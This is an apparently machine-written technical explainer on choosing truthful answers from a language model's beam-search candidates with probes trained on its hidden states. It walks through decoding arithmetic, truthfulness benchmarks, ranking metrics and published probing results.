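# Choosing truthful answers from a language model's beam-search candidates with a scorer trained on its hidden states

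## What is being chosen, and what does the scorer see?

Reranking by hidden states is a method for reducing a language model's false answers without retraining it. The model produces several complete answers to a question, called *candidates*, which together form a *pool*. A small trained model, the *scorer*, computes a score for each candidate from some of the vectors that the language model computed for it. A selection rule then uses the scores to decide which candidate the user gets. The method can help only when the model would otherwise have returned a false answer and the pool contains a true one.

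### How a model comes to have several answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Long products become tiny, so programs usually add logarithms instead.

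In an invented example, a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" For the first token, it gives "Sydney" probability 0.50, "Canberra" 0.30 and "Melbourne" 0.20. A full stop, which ends the answer, then has probability 0.8 after "Sydney" and 0.9 after "Canberra". The complete answer "Sydney." therefore has probability 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40, and "Canberra." has 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27.

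Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, taking the most probable token at each step, and returns "Sydney." *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), points out that it can miss a probable answer that begins with a less probable word. If the full stop after "Sydney" had probability 0.5 in this example, the probability of "Sydney." would fall to 0.25, below that of "Canberra.", but greedy decoding would still start with "Sydney".

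Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the invented model opens with "Canberra" in about three runs out of ten. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution (at 2, the three cities have probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26), and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities; with k = 2, "Melbourne" drops out and "Canberra" rises to 0.375. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and uses a selector to pick one. Without these adjustments to the distribution, four draws would include at least one "Canberra" 76% of the time, and on average two of the four would open with "Sydney".

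Beam search builds its pool of candidates deterministically. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The search holds a fixed number of partial answers, called the beam width. At each step it extends each partial answer by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the running total, and keeps only the extensions with the highest totals.

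With width 2, the first step keeps "Sydney" and "Canberra" and permanently discards "Melbourne". At the second step, "Sydney." has probability 0.40 and "Canberra." has 0.27. Longer continuations of "Sydney" share the remaining 0.10 and those of "Canberra" share the remaining 0.03, so the two finished answers survive. Together they hold 0.67 of the model's probability, with no duplicates. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) reports a similar tendency in real models, where beam search covers more of the probability than random sampling and repeats itself less. Ordinary beam search still returns its most probable answer, which here is "Sydney."

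### What the scorer reads

The model passes its input through a stack of layers before producing next-token probabilities. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state, which is a few thousand numbers long in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, write a hidden state as h with one index for the layer and one for the token. A token's hidden state can draw on all the text before it, so the vector at the end of "Canberra." carries information about the question as well as the answer.

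The usual scorer is a probe, a simple classifier that takes one such vector as its input. In its commonest form it is a logistic regression:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to answers already marked right or wrong. The output s lies between 0 and 1. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that earlier work most often reads the vector at the answer's last token.

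In the example, the probe reads one vector for "Sydney." and scores it 0.2, then reads one for "Canberra." and scores it 0.7. The scores need not add up to 1, because the probe evaluates each candidate separately. It has no access to an encyclopaedia or reference answers when it scores a new question. If the language model's vectors don't encode which city is the capital, a probe this small is unlikely to supply that fact.

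*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) distinguishes external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities, from internal scores, which may use its intermediate computations. External scores include the probability of an answer and the probability that the model writes "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A probe's output is an internal score.

Their paper reports a real case like the Canberra example. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, was asked "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked them the other way, scoring "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW" 0.024. Asking the model to verify its answers helped less, since the wrong "BMW Group" and the correct "Volvo Buses" both scored 0.980. The probe gave its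 highest score, 0.465, to the most complete answer, "Volvo Buses", but that answer never appeared in 1,000 random samples and the researchers had to add it by hand.

All the probe's scores in that case are below 0.5, so it would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones, if it had been used as a yes-or-no detector with the usual threshold. Choosing from a pool is easier because the probe only has to score the correct candidate above the others for the same question.

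### Two selection rules

The simplest rule returns the candidate with the highest s. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses it on four finished answers per question, and Gekhman and colleagues use it on a thousand. In the Canberra example, the user sees "Canberra" because its score of 0.7 is higher than the other candidate's 0.2.

A combined rule keeps the model's own probability in play and returns the candidate with the highest value of

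log p + λ log s

where λ, a number that the designer sets, fixes how much the scorer counts. At λ = 0 the rule is plain beam-search ranking. As λ grows, the rule approaches the choice of the highest s.

| Candidate | p | s | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.40 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −1.24 | −1.72 |
| "Canberra." | 0.27 | 0.7 | −1.31 | −1.38 | −1.49 |

"Sydney." leads by log(0.40/0.27) ≈ 0.393 in log-probability, and "Canberra." leads by log(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.253 in the scorer's log score. "Canberra." therefore has the higher total when λ × 1.253 exceeds 0.393, or when λ is above about 0.31.

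This form has a precedent in speech decoding. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) describes a system that turns recorded brain activity into text. The system uses beam search to find its 100 best transcriptions, then re-scores them with a weighted sum of log-probabilities from several models. The added terms measure how plausible each sentence is as language, whereas a truth scorer's term should measure whether it is correct.

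The reason to keep log p is that the scorer makes mistakes, and a larger pool contains more odd, improbable candidates for it to misjudge. The drawback is that when the language model gives a wrong answer high probability, only a large λ can overturn it. On the published Volvo figures, "Volvo" overtakes "BMW" only when λ exceeds about 3.4, roughly eleven times the value needed for Canberra. Using log p also penalises longer answers, because every extra token lowers p. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also test a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but it still ranks "BMW" first.

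### True, favoured, or marked correct

"Canberra." is true because Canberra is the capital of Australia, regardless of anything about the model. The invented model also internally favours "Canberra.", meaning that a scorer applied to its hidden states ranks that answer first. A probe trained on other data or another layer might rank "Sydney." first, even with the model's hidden states unchanged, so "favours" always means "favours according to this scorer". "Canberra." is correct on a benchmark if the grading procedure accepts that string.

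An answer's truth, grade and score can disagree in any combination. Orgad and colleagues found cases in which a model's hidden states indicated the correct answer while the model kept generating a wrong one. A scorer can also give its highest score to a false answer that many people believe. The answer "Canberra, in the ACT" is true, but a grader that requires an exact match with "Canberra" would mark it wrong. Experiments in this field measure the grade and the score directly, but they measure truth only as accurately as the grader does.

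TruthfulQA is the benchmark with the most direct claim to measure truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The questions are meant to elicit what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because they are likely in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them.

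An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also judge whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. Their best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. They left open whether a model that says "I don't know" in some sense "knows" the answer, noting that interpretability research could not systematically answer this.

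Recent work often uses another language model to grade answers. *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to judge truth and informativeness, then multiplies the two percentages. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this gives 49.39% × 90.22% = 44.56%. The product is not the same as the share of answers that are both true and informative, and it overstates that share if the uninformative answers are mostly true, as "No comment" is.

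TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice scores based on ready-made reference answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability that falls on the true answers. Neither score tests selection from answers the model generated itself. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, says that the benchmark covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness. *Judging by the Cover* shows that six surface features can be used to distinguish true from false answers in the two-choice version without the question.

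TriviaQA tests recall of facts. For *TriviaQA* (2017), Joshi, Choi and colleagues collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts from 14 quiz websites. One question is what solid carbon dioxide is commonly called. They paired the questions with documents for a reading test, but studies of factual recall usually drop the documents and let the model answer from its weights. The grader compares strings and accepts Wikipedia's alternative names for an entity. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) counts typically 5 to 20 accepted forms per question.

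String matching still makes errors. When Joshi and colleagues examined 100 answers that the grader had marked wrong, 3 were valid answers missing from the key, and the key was wrong for another 3. Errors are more common when there is a single reference answer and no aliases. On the four kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues used, exact matching recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, and they used a language model as the grader instead.

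### Measuring the scorer and the pool

The standard measure of a probe is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Orgad and colleagues report 0.85 for their best probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA.

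A high AUC does not guarantee good choices. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two questions. On the easy question, nine correct answers score 0.8 and one wrong answer scores 0.9. On the hard question, the single correct answer scores 0.05 and nine wrong ones score 0.1. The correct answer scores higher in 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUC is 0.81. Yet the highest-scoring answer to each question is wrong. The probe has learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. The 0.85 above comes from one greedy answer per question, so it involves no comparisons between answers to the same question.

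Choosing an answer requires ranking the candidates for the same question. Gekhman and colleagues measure this ranking by pairing each correct answer to a question with each wrong one and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For the Volvo question, the model's probability ranks 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all 8 correctly.

Even a perfect scorer cannot return a correct answer that is not in the pool. Coverage is the share of questions whose pool contains at least one correct candidate. It equals oracle accuracy, the accuracy of a perfect scorer on the same pools, because a perfect scorer picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. In the Canberra example, the pool contains a correct answer with a beam of width 2 but not with a beam of width 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

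A selector can miss many of the correct answers in its candidate pool. Joshi and colleagues tested a classifier that ranked candidate answers found in Wikipedia documents. The correct answer was among the candidates for 71.67% of test questions, but the classifier ranked it first for only 22.45%. Gekhman and colleagues studied answers generated by language models, sampling 1,000 per question from three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions and a randomly chosen sample on 13.3%, so a selector would have to beat random choice by about eight percentage points just to match greedy decoding.

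## Why is a true answer often among the candidates when the first choice is false?

In Gekhman and colleagues' study, coverage exceeded greedy accuracy by about 23 percentage points, so for roughly that share of questions, the model's first choice was false but a true answer was lower in the pool. This happens partly because of the training text and partly because of how a model turns probabilities into an answer one token at a time.

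### Common falsehoods in the training text

A language model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next. Suppose that 60 of 100 sentences about Australia's capital name Sydney and 40 name Canberra. The loss on the city's name is then

L = −0.6 log p(Sydney) − 0.4 log p(Canberra)

which is lowest when p(Sydney) = 0.6 and p(Canberra) = 0.4. Nothing in the formula depends on which city is the capital, so the more common claim ranks first even though it is false. The formula also explains why the true answer survives. As p(Canberra) approaches zero, its term grows without limit, so training pushes hard against ruling out a claim that the text contains.

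The imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA are errors of this kind, and Lin and colleagues compare them with the faulty code that models learn to write from code on GitHub. This cause best explains errors that repeat popular misconceptions. Few people hold any belief, true or false, about which label released a minor singer's records, so errors on such questions need other explanations.

### One answer in several wordings

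A true answer can rank below a false one because its probability is split among more wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. If the options include "computer", any probability the model gives to "PC" isn't counted toward it, although both words express the same idea. To correct for this, they reweighted each option by how likely it already was in the context of the task.

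*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model splits about half of the first token's probability among three openings of that answer: "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, so it writes "Mos" (0.312), which begins a wrong answer. But a pool of candidates can include the true answer through any of its three openings. Four random draws would include at least one of these openings about 93% of the time, and a beam of width 2 would keep "Saint" after the first step, because the tokens other than these four have a total probability of only about 0.2.

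To find out how often this happens, the researchers tested nine instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. The sum was at least 0.2 for 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, and the share rose with model size.

Those percentages overstate how close the models came to the truth. In about 80% of these cases, the model wrote an acceptable first token but continued it wrongly, for instance by following "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". The probability of "Adam" includes both names. In the remaining cases, the first token did not begin any accepted form of the answer, as with "Mos". These cases make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

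Small models and models without instruction tuning split the true answer's probability among different wordings the most. Larger instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate it on one wording, and they fail when a wrong first token is even more probable. The probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest.

Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings does not always put the true answer first, either. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), synonyms cannot change the result if the strings outside the list of options hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the Canberra example from the previous section, "Sydney." leads "Canberra." by 0.13 and all other strings hold 0.33, so synonyms could change the result. But Sydney still comes first after the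 wordings are added up, with 0.50 for all strings that begin with "Sydney" and 0.30 for those that begin with "Canberra".

### A wrong first token

A model cannot change a token it has already written. Once it has written "Sydney", every later token is conditioned on "Sydney", and a fluent continuation of the mistake becomes more probable than a correction.

To measure how much an answer depends on its first token, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started the response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it with greedy decoding. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and counted only answers of at least two tokens, since otherwise the hint would be the whole answer. On three English benchmarks, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token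 lowered accuracy in every model.

When the correct first token was the model's second to fifth choice, the hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors. A beam of width 5 keeps those choices after the first step, although it may drop them later. When the correct token ranked below the top thousand, the hint fixed fewer than a third of the errors, and no ordinary beam would have kept that token.

The hint comes from the answer key, so it is a diagnostic and cannot improve a model in use. It also reveals part of the answer, which may help a model guess what it could not recall. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones that named the same type of thing and had a similar prior probability. The models continued the correct openings more confidently. But when the researchers searched over first characters without the answer key, accuracy rose little, because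 the models were still more confident in their own wrong start. Trying more openings is therefore not enough if the model's confidence alone determines which answer is chosen.

The uncertainty is also easiest to see at the start. Sok and colleagues found that the spread of the next-token distribution peaks at the first answer token. They could separate right from wrong answers using that spread alone, with an AUC of about 0.6 to 0.85. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found a similar pattern in longer texts with false passages marked token by token. The first false token was far easier to detect than those after it.

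### The most probable whole answer

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer under the model, as in the version of the Canberra example with a less probable full stop. The mistake can come after the first token. In a worked example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), greedy search starts well with "A" but then picks "B", the most likely second token. Picking "C" instead, with a probability of only 0.3, leads to a sequence with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054, which is higher than that of the greedy sequence.

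This cause has only a small effect on short factual answers. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the most probable of their 1,000 samples, accuracy was 22.3%, or 1.1 percentage points above greedy decoding. Most of the 23-point gap remained, so in most cases the model gave a false answer the highest probability.

More thorough search can make the output worse. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), a study of machine translation, used exact search and found that beam search had missed the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. That output was often an empty string. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), some researchers explain such results by noting that even the most probable long output can have very little probability, so small estimation errors determine which output ranks first. The problem is milder for short answers, where one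 string may have most of the probability, as "BMW" does in the Volvo case.

### A test of what the hidden states rank

If a model gives a false answer the highest probability, choosing by probability cannot correct the error. A scorer can correct it only if the hidden states carry information that the probabilities do not reflect. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether they do in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

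Their questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has one correct answer among many possible ones, so guessing rarely works. The test sets contained 1,770 questions for Llama, 1,683 for Mistral and 1,735 for Gemma. For each question, the researchers took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from another family, graded them. The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it.

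Their measure of knowledge is the within-question ranking share from the previous section. For a score S, and a question q with a set A of correct answers and a set B of wrong ones, it is

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (|A| × |B|)

where a is a correct answer and b a wrong one. K is 1 only if every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and the paper calls this full knowledge. The definition gives no credit for ties. It also avoids judging a model by one output, which may depend on the decoding method.

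The full scores for the Volvo B58 question show how the count works.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
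| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. Normalising for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. When the researchers asked the model to verify each answer, "Volvo Buses" scored above three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scored above two, so K is 5/8. The probe's lowest score for a correct answer, 0.080, is slightly above its highest for a wrong one, 0.065, so K is 1.

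The probe was linear and learned from 2,000 other questions about the same four relations. In all 12 combinations of the three models and four relations, it had a higher average K than any score based on token probabilities, and every difference was statistically significant. Its average relative advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The second-best score in every comparison was the model's own verification, ahead of the probability of the answer. Verification can therefore recover some of what direct answering misses without reading any hidden states.

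### What the probe gains when it chooses

Ranking pairs of answers well is easier than putting a correct answer first among a thousand. The same study measured the accuracy of each method of choosing an answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
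| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's first choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Oracle | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

The oracle's 44.3% is consistent with a separate count in the paper, in which 56% of the questions had no correct sample. For the last row, the researchers added the true answer to any pool that lacked it.

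The probe scores 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding, which is (23.7 − 21.2) / (44.3 − 21.2) ≈ 11% of the distance to the oracle. The share is about 15% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 4% for Gemma. Choosing the most probable sample gives 1.1 of the 2.5 points, so the probe adds 1.4 points beyond better search. The table has no row for choosing by the model's verification score, so it doesn't show whether a probe is needed for that improvement.

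Gemma had the largest advantage in K but the smallest gain in accuracy. These results are compatible because K counts all pairs in pools with the true answer added, whereas a single wrong answer with a high score is enough to make the final choice wrong. Gemma also had the highest oracle accuracy, so its pools contained many correct answers that the probe failed to rank first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these were lucky guesses. A probe would not be expected to score a guess highly if the hidden states do not support it.

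### True answers that never reach the pool

Other questions have the reverse problem, where the probe would choose the true answer but the model doesn't generate it. According to the same paper's introduction, on 9% of questions the true answer did not appear in 1,000 samples, yet the probe scored it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it.

A later section of the paper gives 7.2%, using a stricter definition. It requires that no sample was correct in any wording, that the probe ranked every pair correctly, and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 0.01. The last requirement is new and guards against counting an answer that the samples missed by chance. It should rule out very few cases, because 1,000 independent draws would miss an answer with a probability of 0.01 only about once in 23,000 attempts. The two figures are best read as a range for the same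 effect.

Drawing more samples would add few of these answers to the pool. When Mistral was asked about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the share of probability that the pool covered. A beam of any practical width would also miss "Volvo Buses", which has a probability near zero.

Adding the true answers raised the probe's accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. The new figure is not comparable with the oracle's 44.3%, because every pool now contains a correct answer and a perfect selector would score 100%. The 8.3-point rise may also be partly due to how the added answers were written. They have the same form as the correct answers in the probe's training data, all of which matched the reference text exactly.

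### Reasoning before answering

The models in these experiments had to answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. Research from 2026 indicates that writing out reasoning first brings up facts that are missing from direct answers, even when the question needs no logical steps.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall on request. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, it must be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

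Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%, and with reasoning only 11% to 12%. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. But the pattern of failures also suggests a problem with recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts on the most visited pages and 94.5% of those on the least visited, while its direct recall of the stored facts fell much further, from 84.6% to 63.3%.

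The most relevant results for reranking come from questions that reverse the order of the Wikipedia text. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts when asked this way, compared with 82.9% when the question followed the text's order. But when the models were given a list of options, none of the 13 did worse on the reversed questions. They could recognise answers that they had trouble producing, and a scorer needs this ability to choose among finished candidates.

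Reasoning also helps smaller open models. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that it raised GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than one point. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised GPT-OSS-20B to 70.0%, though this changes the weights. The trained model often named the right answer sooner rather than reasoning more deeply.

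*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage, or how often the sampled answers include a correct one, which limits how well any selector can do. The study drew up to 100 answers per question from three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). One of its two benchmarks used the same four relations as the probe study. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both benchmarks, and in some settings nearly doubled it. Reasoning therefore adds correct answers to pools that would otherwise lack them, rather than only moving an already likely correct answer into first place. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, which suggests that breaking a problem into steps is not the main reason for the gain.

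One reason is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Single-answer accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the four relations. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so switching on the reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real reasoning.

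The other reason is that related facts help the model recall the fact it needs. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers took the facts from that reasoning, removed the one that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning off, and the model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king instead.

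Recalled facts can also be false, which makes a wrong answer more likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, versus 26.4% of those with at least one error. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared texts for the same question.

Candidates could also be chosen by the facts stated in their reasoning texts. In a simulation on SimpleQA-Verified, keeping only the reasoning texts that stated facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. On the four relations, the same filters raised it from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the facts itself, but it used web search, so the simulation doesn't measure how well a probe could make the same choice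 from hidden states.

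## How is the scorer built and trained?

To train a scorer, its designer runs text labeled true or false through the language model, saves the hidden states, and fits a small model to predict the labels from them.

### An early classifier of true and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early classifier of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made a true sentence from one row of a table and a false version by substituting a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the vector at the final word from five of the 32 layers.

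They trained their classifier, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with about 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written itself, which are closer to the candidates in a pool. On 245 such sentences, checked by three people, it reached 64% accuracy using the best layer. It called about 70% of them true, although only 48.6% were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 brought accuracy to 71%. Reranking picks the highest score and needs no threshold, so this fault would not affect it. But the best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, which Azaria and Mitchell could not explain, so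 the best layer for one kind of text may not be the best for another.

### Collecting answers and marking them

A scorer for reranking should learn from answers that the model produced. Orgad and colleagues used greedy decoding to generate each model's answers to up to 10,000 training questions per dataset. They usually marked an answer correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative, and they left out refusals.

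Gekhman and colleagues instead collected one correct and one wrong answer to each question. They kept a training question only if the model's greedy answer exactly matched the reference, and used that answer as the correct example. They then drew 200 more answers at temperature 2, which makes mistakes more common, used Qwen2.5-14B to mark them, and picked one of the wrong answers at random as the other example. This gave 2,000 training questions, 500 for each relation. A probe trained on half as many did almost as well. They also removed questions that overlapped with the test set. For marriages, they made sure that no person asked about in training was the answer to a test question, since the two questions would test the same fact.

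The two ways of marking answers make different errors. Exact matching misses most of the correct answers on these relations, but it never accepts a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues checked 1,080 of the language model's judgments by hand. The model had rejected almost no correct answers, but up to 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong, depending on the relation. Their training set avoids the weakness of each method by taking correct examples from exact matching and wrong examples from the language model. If exact matching had also supplied the wrong examples, "Volvo" could have been marked wrong when the reference was "Volvo Buses", and the probe might have learned to prefer the reference's wording.

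Overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem. Exact matching was 98% to 99% accurate in the same check because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1.

A scorer for beam search should probably be trained on beam-search candidates. Neither of these training sets contains any, since their answers came from greedy decoding and random sampling. A wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 may be odd and easy to reject, whereas the wrong answers in a beam are those to which the model assigns the highest probability. A beam can also contain several wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "Canberra, Australia". Labeling only one of them correct would train the scorer to distinguish between wordings instead of between true and false answers.

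### Choosing the layer and the token

An answer of ten tokens in a model with 32 layers has 320 hidden states. Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe on each one and keeping the probe that does best on a separate set of development questions. Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers often work best. They also compared the outputs of different components within a layer, but the choice of component made no significant difference.

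The choice of token can matter more. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the answer is "Hartford", but many tokens may follow it. Orgad and colleagues call the tokens of "Hartford" the exact answer tokens, because changing them would change whether the response is correct. The table shows the AUC of their probes on TriviaQA.

| Token that the probe reads | Mistral-7b-Instruct | Llama-3-8b-Instruct |
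|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Taking the hidden states from the answer itself instead of the end of the response raised the AUC by 0.14 for Mistral, but on the same questions it added only 0.02 for Llama and 0.01 for the version of Mistral without instruction tuning.

To find the exact answer, the researchers first searched the response for the reference answer. If it was not there, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to copy out the short answer and checked that the copied text appeared in the response. They allowed up to five attempts and dropped the question if all of them failed. When the scorer is in use, there is no reference answer to search for, so a language model has to extract every answer. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the four models successfully extracted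 answers from 95% to 99% of their own responses.

This procedure may also affect the measured AUC. String matching located the correct answers, while a language model located most of the wrong ones. If the two methods place the end of an answer differently, a probe could learn that difference. Extracting every answer the same way would prevent this. The problem hardly arises when the prompt asks for only the answer, as Gekhman and colleagues' prompt did.

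The first row of the table shows that a good AUC does not guarantee that a scorer can choose between candidates. A probe at the last token of the question reaches 0.76, although the model has not yet written any of its answer. It can do so by detecting which questions the model is likely to get right. All candidates for a question share that hidden state, so a scorer that read it would give them all the same score and be useless for choosing between them, even though its AUC is higher than that of Mistral's last response token.

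### Fitting the scorer to marks or to pairs

Let z stand for w · h + b, so that the logistic probe's score is s = σ(z). The usual way to fit the probe is to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N marked answers:

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the Canberra example, the score of 0.7 for "Canberra." adds −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36 to the sum, and the score of 0.2 for "Sydney." adds −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. The training procedure adjusts w and b to make the average as small as possible.

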